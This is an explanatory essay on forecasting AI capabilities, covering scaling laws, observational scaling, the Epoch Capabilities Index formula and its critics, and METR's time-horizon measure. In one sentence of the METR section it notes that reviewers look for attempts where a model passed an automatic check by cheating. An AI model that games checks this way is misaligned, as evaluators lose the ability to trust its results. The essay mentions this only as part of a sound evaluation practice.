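Cases where loss predicts task scores well don't show how common such cases are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough with falling loss for a simple formula to fit. On the others, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, were very noisy, or jumped suddenly. The models came from a single study, so 39% isn't a general success rate, but the tasks were standard ones that researchers commonly use.

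Lourie and colleagues also found that the trends depended on details that a forecaster might not think to record. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure loss on some common text. When they compared two training collections on a test of answering questions in conversation, which collection seemed better depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or on computer code. In another case, two research groups used the same training text and the same test of common sense. One group's scores rose steadily and the other's went up and down, possibly because the groups differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

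According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), pretraining loss tracks capability as long as the training data stays the same, even if the model's size, design or tokenizer changes. Loss is therefore useful to a developer comparing designs, but less useful for forecasting AI progress over several years, because developers change their data from one generation of models to the next.

Even with the data fixed, the model with the lowest loss may not be the best one to build on. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's parameters small. One model reached a loss of 2.609 with the usual weight decay, and versions with stronger weight decay reached 2.621 and 2.706. After further training on reasoning tasks, the two versions with higher loss did noticeably better. The smaller of the two increases in loss, 0.012, is about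 half the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

Average loss is an imperfect guide to what a model can do partly because it gives the same weight to a comma as to the digit that decides a calculation. A model can improve on one and get worse on the other without much change in the average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's task scores from its losses on individual tokens and its earlier accuracy. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve. It also did well on tasks and model families that weren't in its training data. However, nobody can write the relationship it learned as a simple formula and check whether it makes sense far outside the data.

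### Forecasting from public models

All of these methods require training a series of models or knowing how others trained theirs. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or training compute, and its charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders therefore could not have made the forecast or extended it to the next model.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid this problem by starting from published benchmark scores. They collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, then looked for a few underlying dimensions along which the models varied. The first accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. (Epoch AI's capability index goes further and uses a single number.) Within each family, the first dimension rose linearly with the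 logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into these basic abilities. After adjusting for that, the researchers could predict all the models' scores on a harder task with a single S-shaped curve.

Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the curves predicted fairly well where performance would rise, although most of the weaker models scored close to chance. With many more models included, the jump became a steep but smooth curve. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because they couldn't have adjusted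 the curves to suit the new models.

They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of tasks for AI agents, using only results from weaker models. The predictions were accurate, but the test was small. GPT-4 was the only held-out model on one collection, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the only two on the other.

These predictions require the stronger model's scores on the simple benchmarks. A forecaster can use them to estimate how an existing model will probably do on a test that nobody has run yet. To predict how a model will do in two years, the forecaster first has to predict its scores on the simple benchmarks, from compute or from a trend over time, and the errors in that step carry over. Marin's project combines the approaches by predicting basic scores from compute, then using those to predict scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K.

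### What reinforcement learning and reasoning changed

In 2023, pretraining accounted for nearly all of a model's exam results. OpenAI trained GPT-4 further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for answers that people preferred, but the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams before and after this training. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and programming, and trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so two models with the same pretraining loss can now get very different scores.

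Pretraining loss still helps predict the final model's performance, at least in small experiments. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied chess models of up to 1 billion parameters, from pretraining on records of human games to reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, pretraining loss predicted final performance well. Models with more pretraining also improved faster once reinforcement learning began. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. To use this relationship, a forecaster needs to know how much compute will go into reinforcement learning.

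Another useful predictor is "pass@k", the chance that at least one of a model's k attempts at a problem is right. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts, for example, has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to partly trained models and found that those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally did better afterwards. Reinforcement learning can make successful attempts more common by rewarding them, but it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds.

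How much reinforcement learning helps depends on what the model saw in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied the number of hard problems in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning helped most when models had seen a few of these problems, raising success within 128 attempts by more than 22 points on the longest problems. It added little when pretraining had covered much of the material. A curve fitted to models from one of these situations would give poor predictions in the other.

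A lower loss can even come with worse reasoning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tested the effect of including some ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Including it lowered the models' final pretraining loss in all eight versions of the experiment, but usually made them worse at reasoning. Ranking the finished models by loss would therefore often have put the weaker reasoner first.

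How much a model reasons when it is used also affects what it can do, but not its pretraining loss. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only for models trained with more than about 10²³ operations. Ruan and colleagues could use weaker models to predict this kind of gain. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to repeated attempts at programming problems, with an average error of 2.8 points. In their results, extra attempts helped well-trained models more than poorly trained ones, so the effects of training and extra attempts can't be forecast separately and then added. The budgets in those experiments were small by current standards. The much larger token budgets that McFadyen and colleagues tested raised FrontierMath scores without changing any model's pretraining loss.

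## The Epoch Capabilities Index as a measure of general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number for its general capability, whereas Ruan and colleagues summarised benchmark scores with a few dimensions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The index covers models released years apart, so forecasters can draw a trend line through the scores and extend it. The meaning of the line's slope depends on how the index's units are defined.

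### Why benchmarks have to be stitched together

A benchmark gives useful information only about models of roughly the right level. A bad model scores 0%, but so does a much worse one, and a good model and an excellent one may both score close to 100%. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means that the best models get so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. Nobody can follow long-run progress on a single test. Some early values of the index show the problem:

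| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.1 | – | 6% | 0% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140.5 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

OTIS Mock AIME imitates a US high school competition and is much harder than GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but both can be compared with GPT-4, which scored far higher than Llama 2-7B on GSM8K and far lower than GPT-5 on OTIS Mock AIME. With enough overlaps like these, a statistical model can place all the tests and models on one scale.

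### The formula

Ho and colleagues predict each score with

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here score(m, b) is the expected score of model m on benchmark b, from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

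The slope, α_b, determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
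| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating two models that are both near its level. WeirdML separates models less sharply, but over a wider range.

To go from a score back to a capability, we can turn the formula around. If a model scores p, then

C_m − D_b = ln(p/(1 − p))/α_b

With a slope of 1, a model scores 27% if its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and 88% if its capability is two units above. Going from 50% to 88% therefore requires twice the capability gain of going from 27% to 50%. With the slopes in the table, going from 50% to 88% corresponds to a gain of about 10 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 25 on WeirdML.

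The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. They usually apply it to single questions, each marked right or wrong. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question with a graded answer, because many benchmarks publish only average scores. This makes more data usable, but it also means that splitting a benchmark into two halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

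### Fitting everything at once

Nobody observes capability, difficulty or slope directly. If a model scores 25% on a new benchmark, the benchmark may be hard or the model may be weak. Other scores help to tell which, since a benchmark must be hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated all three quantities together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. It did not use release dates or training compute.

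Epoch AI has since replaced this with a Bayesian version, which estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity. A model's published ECI is the average of its range, and Epoch also gives a 90% interval. Epoch's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Epoch reports scores for 264 models.

Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for known errors in benchmarks. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so a perfect model could have scored only 57%. On the corrected scale, GPT-5's score of 25% becomes about 44%. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example from different reasoning settings, Epoch keeps the highest. The index therefore describes models near their best, which may be well above what an ordinary user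 gets.

### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences the same, and so all the predictions too. The unit is just as free. If we divide every capability and difficulty by k and multiply every slope by k, the predictions again stay the same:

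kα_b(C_m/k − D_b/k) = α_b(C_m − D_b)

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65. Epoch instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because a different choice of zero would give a different percentage.

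Comparisons between gaps stay the same when a scale's zero and unit change. In Ho and colleagues' results, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and the reasoning model o1-mini is at 2.16, about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It would still be halfway on Epoch's scale. The ECI resembles Celsius in this respect, provided its steps really are equal.

### One general ability or several

A single number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI found that they do, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

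Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. In a school, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, any two benchmarks will probably both score a 2025 model above one from 2019. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. Model size can have a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor in the scores was largely a proxy for parameter count. Kearns's alternative, which treats size as an input to several capabilities, predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method based on Ruan and colleagues' work.

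Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for whatever the general number misses. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component captures about half of the variation, and gives every benchmark a positive weight of roughly similar size, as a general ability should. (Ruan and colleagues' first dimension captured nearly 80%, but on only eight benchmarks, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.)

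The second component is barely larger than expected from random data, but it is easy to recognise. Models score high on it if they are good at office tasks and computer use but bad at understanding video and at the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls the component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software engineering benchmark than its general capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a multimodal test. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

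Epoch describes two worlds that could produce scores like these. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The index would look nearly the same in both worlds, but forecasts of how a model will do on an unfamiliar job would differ, because only in the deep world would the model improve at work that nobody had trained it to do. Claudiness is mild evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents doesn't seem to have made Claude exceptional at advanced maths.

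Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160 does as well on maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. But a forecaster can't use these indices to tell whether maths is improving faster than software engineering over the long run, because Epoch scales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

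Researchers have not agreed on the number of dimensions either. They have extracted three factors from one collection of results and eight from another, and the number depends partly on their rule for when to stop extracting factors.

### When two tests of the same question disagree

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) asks whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that a general index misses. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 421 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work or the use of tools. The main results are based on the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

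Zhu first used factor analysis, which considers only the variance that benchmarks share. With three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of this shared variance. This percentage depends on the number of factors, since a single factor would account for all of it by definition.

Zhu decided how many factors to keep by comparing their sizes with those of factors in random data. Size is usually measured by the eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues of all twelve possible factors add up to 12. The largest was 9.53, far above the random-data threshold of 1.79. The next was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this structural test there is one factor, and the work benchmarks do not form a separate ability.

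For the predictive test, Zhu hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average lowered the mean squared error on standardised scores by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so by this test a single number misses some information that helps predict scores.

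The tests give different results because a pattern must stand out from chance in a table with only 96 rows to count as a separate factor, but needs to carry only a little extra information to improve a prediction. That information isn't specific to paid work, because three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks. The gain holds for linear methods, but methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, did better with the single average.

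For most forecasts, a difference between 77% and 81% is small enough to ignore. The effect of time may matter more. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true fall could be zero. Removing the trend also removes real progress, since later models are better. But someone choosing between two models released in the same month can't rely on that trend, and the general number may be less useful to them than to someone comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 one.

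### Where the equal steps come from

Lewis accepts that the index puts models in roughly the right order, but in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* he objects to the distances between them. In the earlier example, going from 50% to 88% counted for twice as much as going from 27% to 50%. That ratio comes from the choice of σ rather than from any measurement, just as the spacing of traditional IQ scores comes from the decision to fit people's ranks to a bell curve.

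Ho and colleagues also tried a different curve, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The table applies both curves, each with a slope of 1, to the same rises in score.

| Rise in score | Capability gained on the S-curve | Capability gained on the clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.07 |

The units differ, so only values within the same column can be compared. On the S-curve, the last rise is worth about as much as the first, while on the clipped line it is worth less than a third as much. Yet the two curves fit the real scores almost equally well, with the S-curve explaining 86.4% of the variation and the line 86.8%. Two other statistical criteria favoured the S-curve, but Ho and colleagues concluded that the two performed similarly.

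Chess ratings once assumed a normal curve, but statisticians switched to a logistic one because there were enough games to show that weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. Lewis thinks AI benchmark scores can't be used to choose between the curves in the same way, because they are too noisy near 0% and 100%, where the curves differ most.

The choice of curve probably makes little difference to the broad picture. Lewis found that ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of scores. But ranks would be a bad measure of the pace of progress. If a company released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, the top rank would rise much further for the same amount of progress.

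Lewis worries that something similar could happen to the ECI through the benchmarks. Suppose that models are improving ever more slowly, while each new benchmark separates them over a narrower range of ability. Scores on the new benchmarks would still climb fast, and progress could look steady. The formula includes a slope for each benchmark to account for this. But it distinguishes slow progress on steep benchmarks from fast progress on shallow ones only by assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. Real benchmarks fit that shape to varying degrees. Without the assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

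If researchers used only benchmarks with equal slopes, as in the Rasch model, a one-unit gain would multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.7 on every benchmark. The units would then have a clear meaning, but they would still measure success on test questions, so Lewis's doubts about inferring real ability from test results would remain.

A version of the index that included older models shows a larger gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, though many users found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The later gap is about 1.0 and the earlier one about 0.6, so the later one is "a little less than twice as large". Ho and colleagues suggest that people had got used to improvements through the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is poor because it rests on few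 scores.

Lewis's simpler explanation is that the gaps reflect the model's assumptions, and that there was never any reason to expect them to match people's impressions. Running more tests on GPT-3 would show whether sparse data is the cause. It wouldn't settle the dispute with Lewis, because more scores can't establish which curve is right, and users' impressions don't come in equal units either.

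### Reading a change of slope as a change of pace

Epoch AI says that the absolute slope of the index is meaningless but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. It describes the scale as linear, so "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch doesn't claim that equal gains on the index mean equal gains in everything people care about. When the index launched, for instance, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

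If Epoch used different models as anchors, the index's unit would change, and so would the slope of its trend. The ratio between the slopes of two periods would stay the same, so a twofold speed-up would still be twofold.

The results also show patterns that the method didn't force. Among models that were the best available at release, capability rose fairly linearly, at 0.55 units a year, even though the scale was fitted without dates. This rate hardly changed when Ho and colleagues left out random groups of benchmarks. Capability also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, and it predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon well (R² = 0.85). A badly distorted scale might not have given such simple relationships. But their simplicity is only an indirect reason to prefer this scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

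Ho and colleagues then tested whether the method could detect a sudden speed-up. They simulated models whose capability began to rise twice as fast, generated benchmark scores for them, and looked for the change using only those scores. Under realistic conditions, the method detected it within two to three months. However, when the simulated models did not speed up, the method still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate. They also assumed that capability has equal steps, so the experiment can't be used to answer Lewis.

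In the real data, the slope rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a speed-up of 1.95 times. This was just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues chose for an alarm. Including models from before 2023 reduced the speed-up to about 1.7 times. Lewis suspects that new benchmarks suited to reasoning models may have produced the change in slope, an explanation he also applies to METR's time horizon.

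Forecasts from the index can fail when the trend bends, as it did here. Extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, probably because reasoning models were about to spread. Ho and colleagues extended the later trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4, roughly two more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Their forecast is exact and easy to score against a fixed version of the index, but it doesn't specify what a model at 4.4 could do that one at 2.65 cannot.

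### Few models, few benchmarks

Educational testers have long used item response theory, but with far more data than the ECI has. A test of human ability may have hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of people. Lewis counted about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the ECI, with most models tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. The index also has to put easy old tests and hard new ones on the same scale. Educational testers call this vertical scaling when they follow children through school, and they know it is error-prone. Depending on the method, the gaps between the same children's scores can appear to grow or shrink as they get older.

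Ho and colleagues estimated 253 free parameters from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per parameter. Their difficulty estimates were least certain for the newest benchmarks. Few models had done well on these, and scores near zero are compatible with almost any high difficulty, so Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks are. This is a problem for forecasters because the newest benchmarks are also the ones that distinguish the newest models from each other.

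Epoch AI now reduces the problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. The Bayesian version also shows the remaining uncertainty. Its estimates of capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated, so an error in one tends to bring errors in the others. The published intervals account for this, but not for the possibility that a curve other than the S-curve would space the models differently.

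More dimensions make the shortage worse. Researchers who extended the index to four skills in 2026 and included human test-takers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs. At first, repeated runs of the same program produced different sets of skills. They produced the same set only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that a new model is probably better than its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved the forecast dates for AI overtaking them by months or years.

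Overlap between benchmark results matters as much as the number of benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's because these benchmarks share so few results with the public ones.

Deliberate training for the tests could distort the index too. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements with ones they don't. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

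## METR's time horizon as a measure of capability

A score of 150 on the Epoch index means little to someone who hasn't seen other models' scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability in a more familiar unit, the time people need to do a task. If a model has a 50% time horizon of four hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert four hours.

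### Horizon length and t-AGI

In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Cotra used the term "effective horizon length" for the amount of experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take months when it is learning to run a company. In Cotra's calculation, training compute rises in proportion to the horizon length, so the forecast date depended heavily on how long a horizon transformative AI would need.

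Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, applied a similar idea to finished systems in 2023. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t per task. For example, a one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures, and a one-day AGI to review scientific papers. This replaces the single date of AGI with a scale. But like *Levels of AGI*, it came without a full list of tasks, so nobody could measure where a system stood.

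In March 2025, Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR published a measurable version of the idea. They narrowed "most cognitive tasks" to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and tested only whether a model passed, not whether it beat an expert. A model with a one-hour time horizon therefore falls well short of a one-hour AGI.

### From timed tasks to a number of hours

Version 1.1 of METR's suite, from January 2026, has 228 tasks. The 66 shortest, called SWAA, are single steps of software work that take a person seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of longer tasks, and five are machine learning research problems from the benchmark RE-Bench. No task takes a person more than 30 hours.

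According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the two and a half hours an ordinary average would give. For tasks without reliable human times, METR relies mostly on expert estimates.

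Each model then attempts each task several times, and automatic checks mark every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for attempts in which the model passed the check by cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, separately for each model:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The curve crosses 50% where t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Turning the formula around gives the horizon for any other success rate:

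p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The table applies this to two imaginary models with the same 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Horizon at β = 1 | Horizon at β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 240 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 80% | 60 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 20 seconds |

METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% horizon. The last row shows how much that figure would depend on the shape of the curve. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

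The 80% horizon isn't fully independent evidence either. A single curve with two parameters has to fit both easy and hard tasks, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon. The curve flattens to fit the new successes, and a flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

### What a time horizon doesn't mean

METR has repeatedly had to correct misreadings of its chart.

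- The horizon is not how long a model can work on its own. It describes how long the tasks take people. On tasks they complete, models are typically several times faster than humans.
- A two-hour horizon does not mean that each two-hour task is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.
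- A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day's work in any job. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can check.
- Horizons vary enormously between domains. Kwa reports that they are fairly similar for maths but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a four-hour horizon in software might manage only two to six minutes there.
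- Long tasks aren't piles of short ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out.

METR's own engineers were about ten times faster at tasks from METR's codebase than contractors who were new to the code, so a "two-hour task" might take someone who knows the code 12 minutes.

Kwa also warns against treating the horizon as a list of work to hand over. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways, which take people longer to fix. (The title of the METR paper was originally about "long tasks". The authors later changed this to "long software tasks".)

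### The trend, and the end of the ruler

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet six years later. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Kwa considers the growth rate and this date the most important results, and the horizon of any single model much less important.

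| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | about 50 minutes | |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

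The first three figures come from the original version of the suite and the last three from version 1.1. For the revision, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The long-run doubling time came to 196 days, close to the old figure, but the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, to 131 days. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had actual human times for only five of those 31.

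In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had included a small penalty on β that made every curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake had inflated recent horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20%.

By then the suite had too few hard tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A LessWrong essay, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, had complained that METR lacked tasks taking between 16 hours and five days. The essay also objected that METR didn't test models inside Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools many engineers use, though METR lists both among the software it may use for an evaluation.

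METR published a new set of results in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tasks in the new suite are more open-ended and much longer. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A doubling every four months is closer to this recent rate than to the one in the original chart, though some news stories attribute it to that chart.

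Forecasters who trusted the older trend were too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend alone would have implied slightly less than 20 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) already thought the forecast much too low, writing in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* after Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least once. By November the best models had a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, which was roughly Cotra's 80th percentile. METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is imperfect.

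### Uncertain hours, steadier doublings

Kwa says of the published interval for Opus 4.5 that "we mean those error bars", and that the model's true horizon could easily have been 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In March 2026, his METR colleague Alexander Barry tested how much the estimates change when an analyst makes different but reasonable choices.

| Change | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
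| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Fit a different curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Use only private tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Allow for errors in task lengths | Down by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | Down by 10–15% |
| Drop the SWAA tasks | Less than 10% |

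The private-task result comes almost entirely from a few RE-Bench problems that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. When Barry changed the data so that it passed every task that takes people under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The original curve had to be shallow to allow for those few failures. Without them it could be steeper, so it dropped below 50% at a shorter task length. It is a flaw in the measure that a model's 50% horizon can fall when it makes fewer mistakes, even if the flaw is small for most models.

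Most of Barry's changes lower the recent horizons, but at least one change raises them. METR excludes failed human attempts, and many of the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa explains that METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

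The trend in time horizons is much more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 doesn't change the ratios between them. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR's most skilled contractors tended to take the hardest tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

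### Equal multiples, unequal steps

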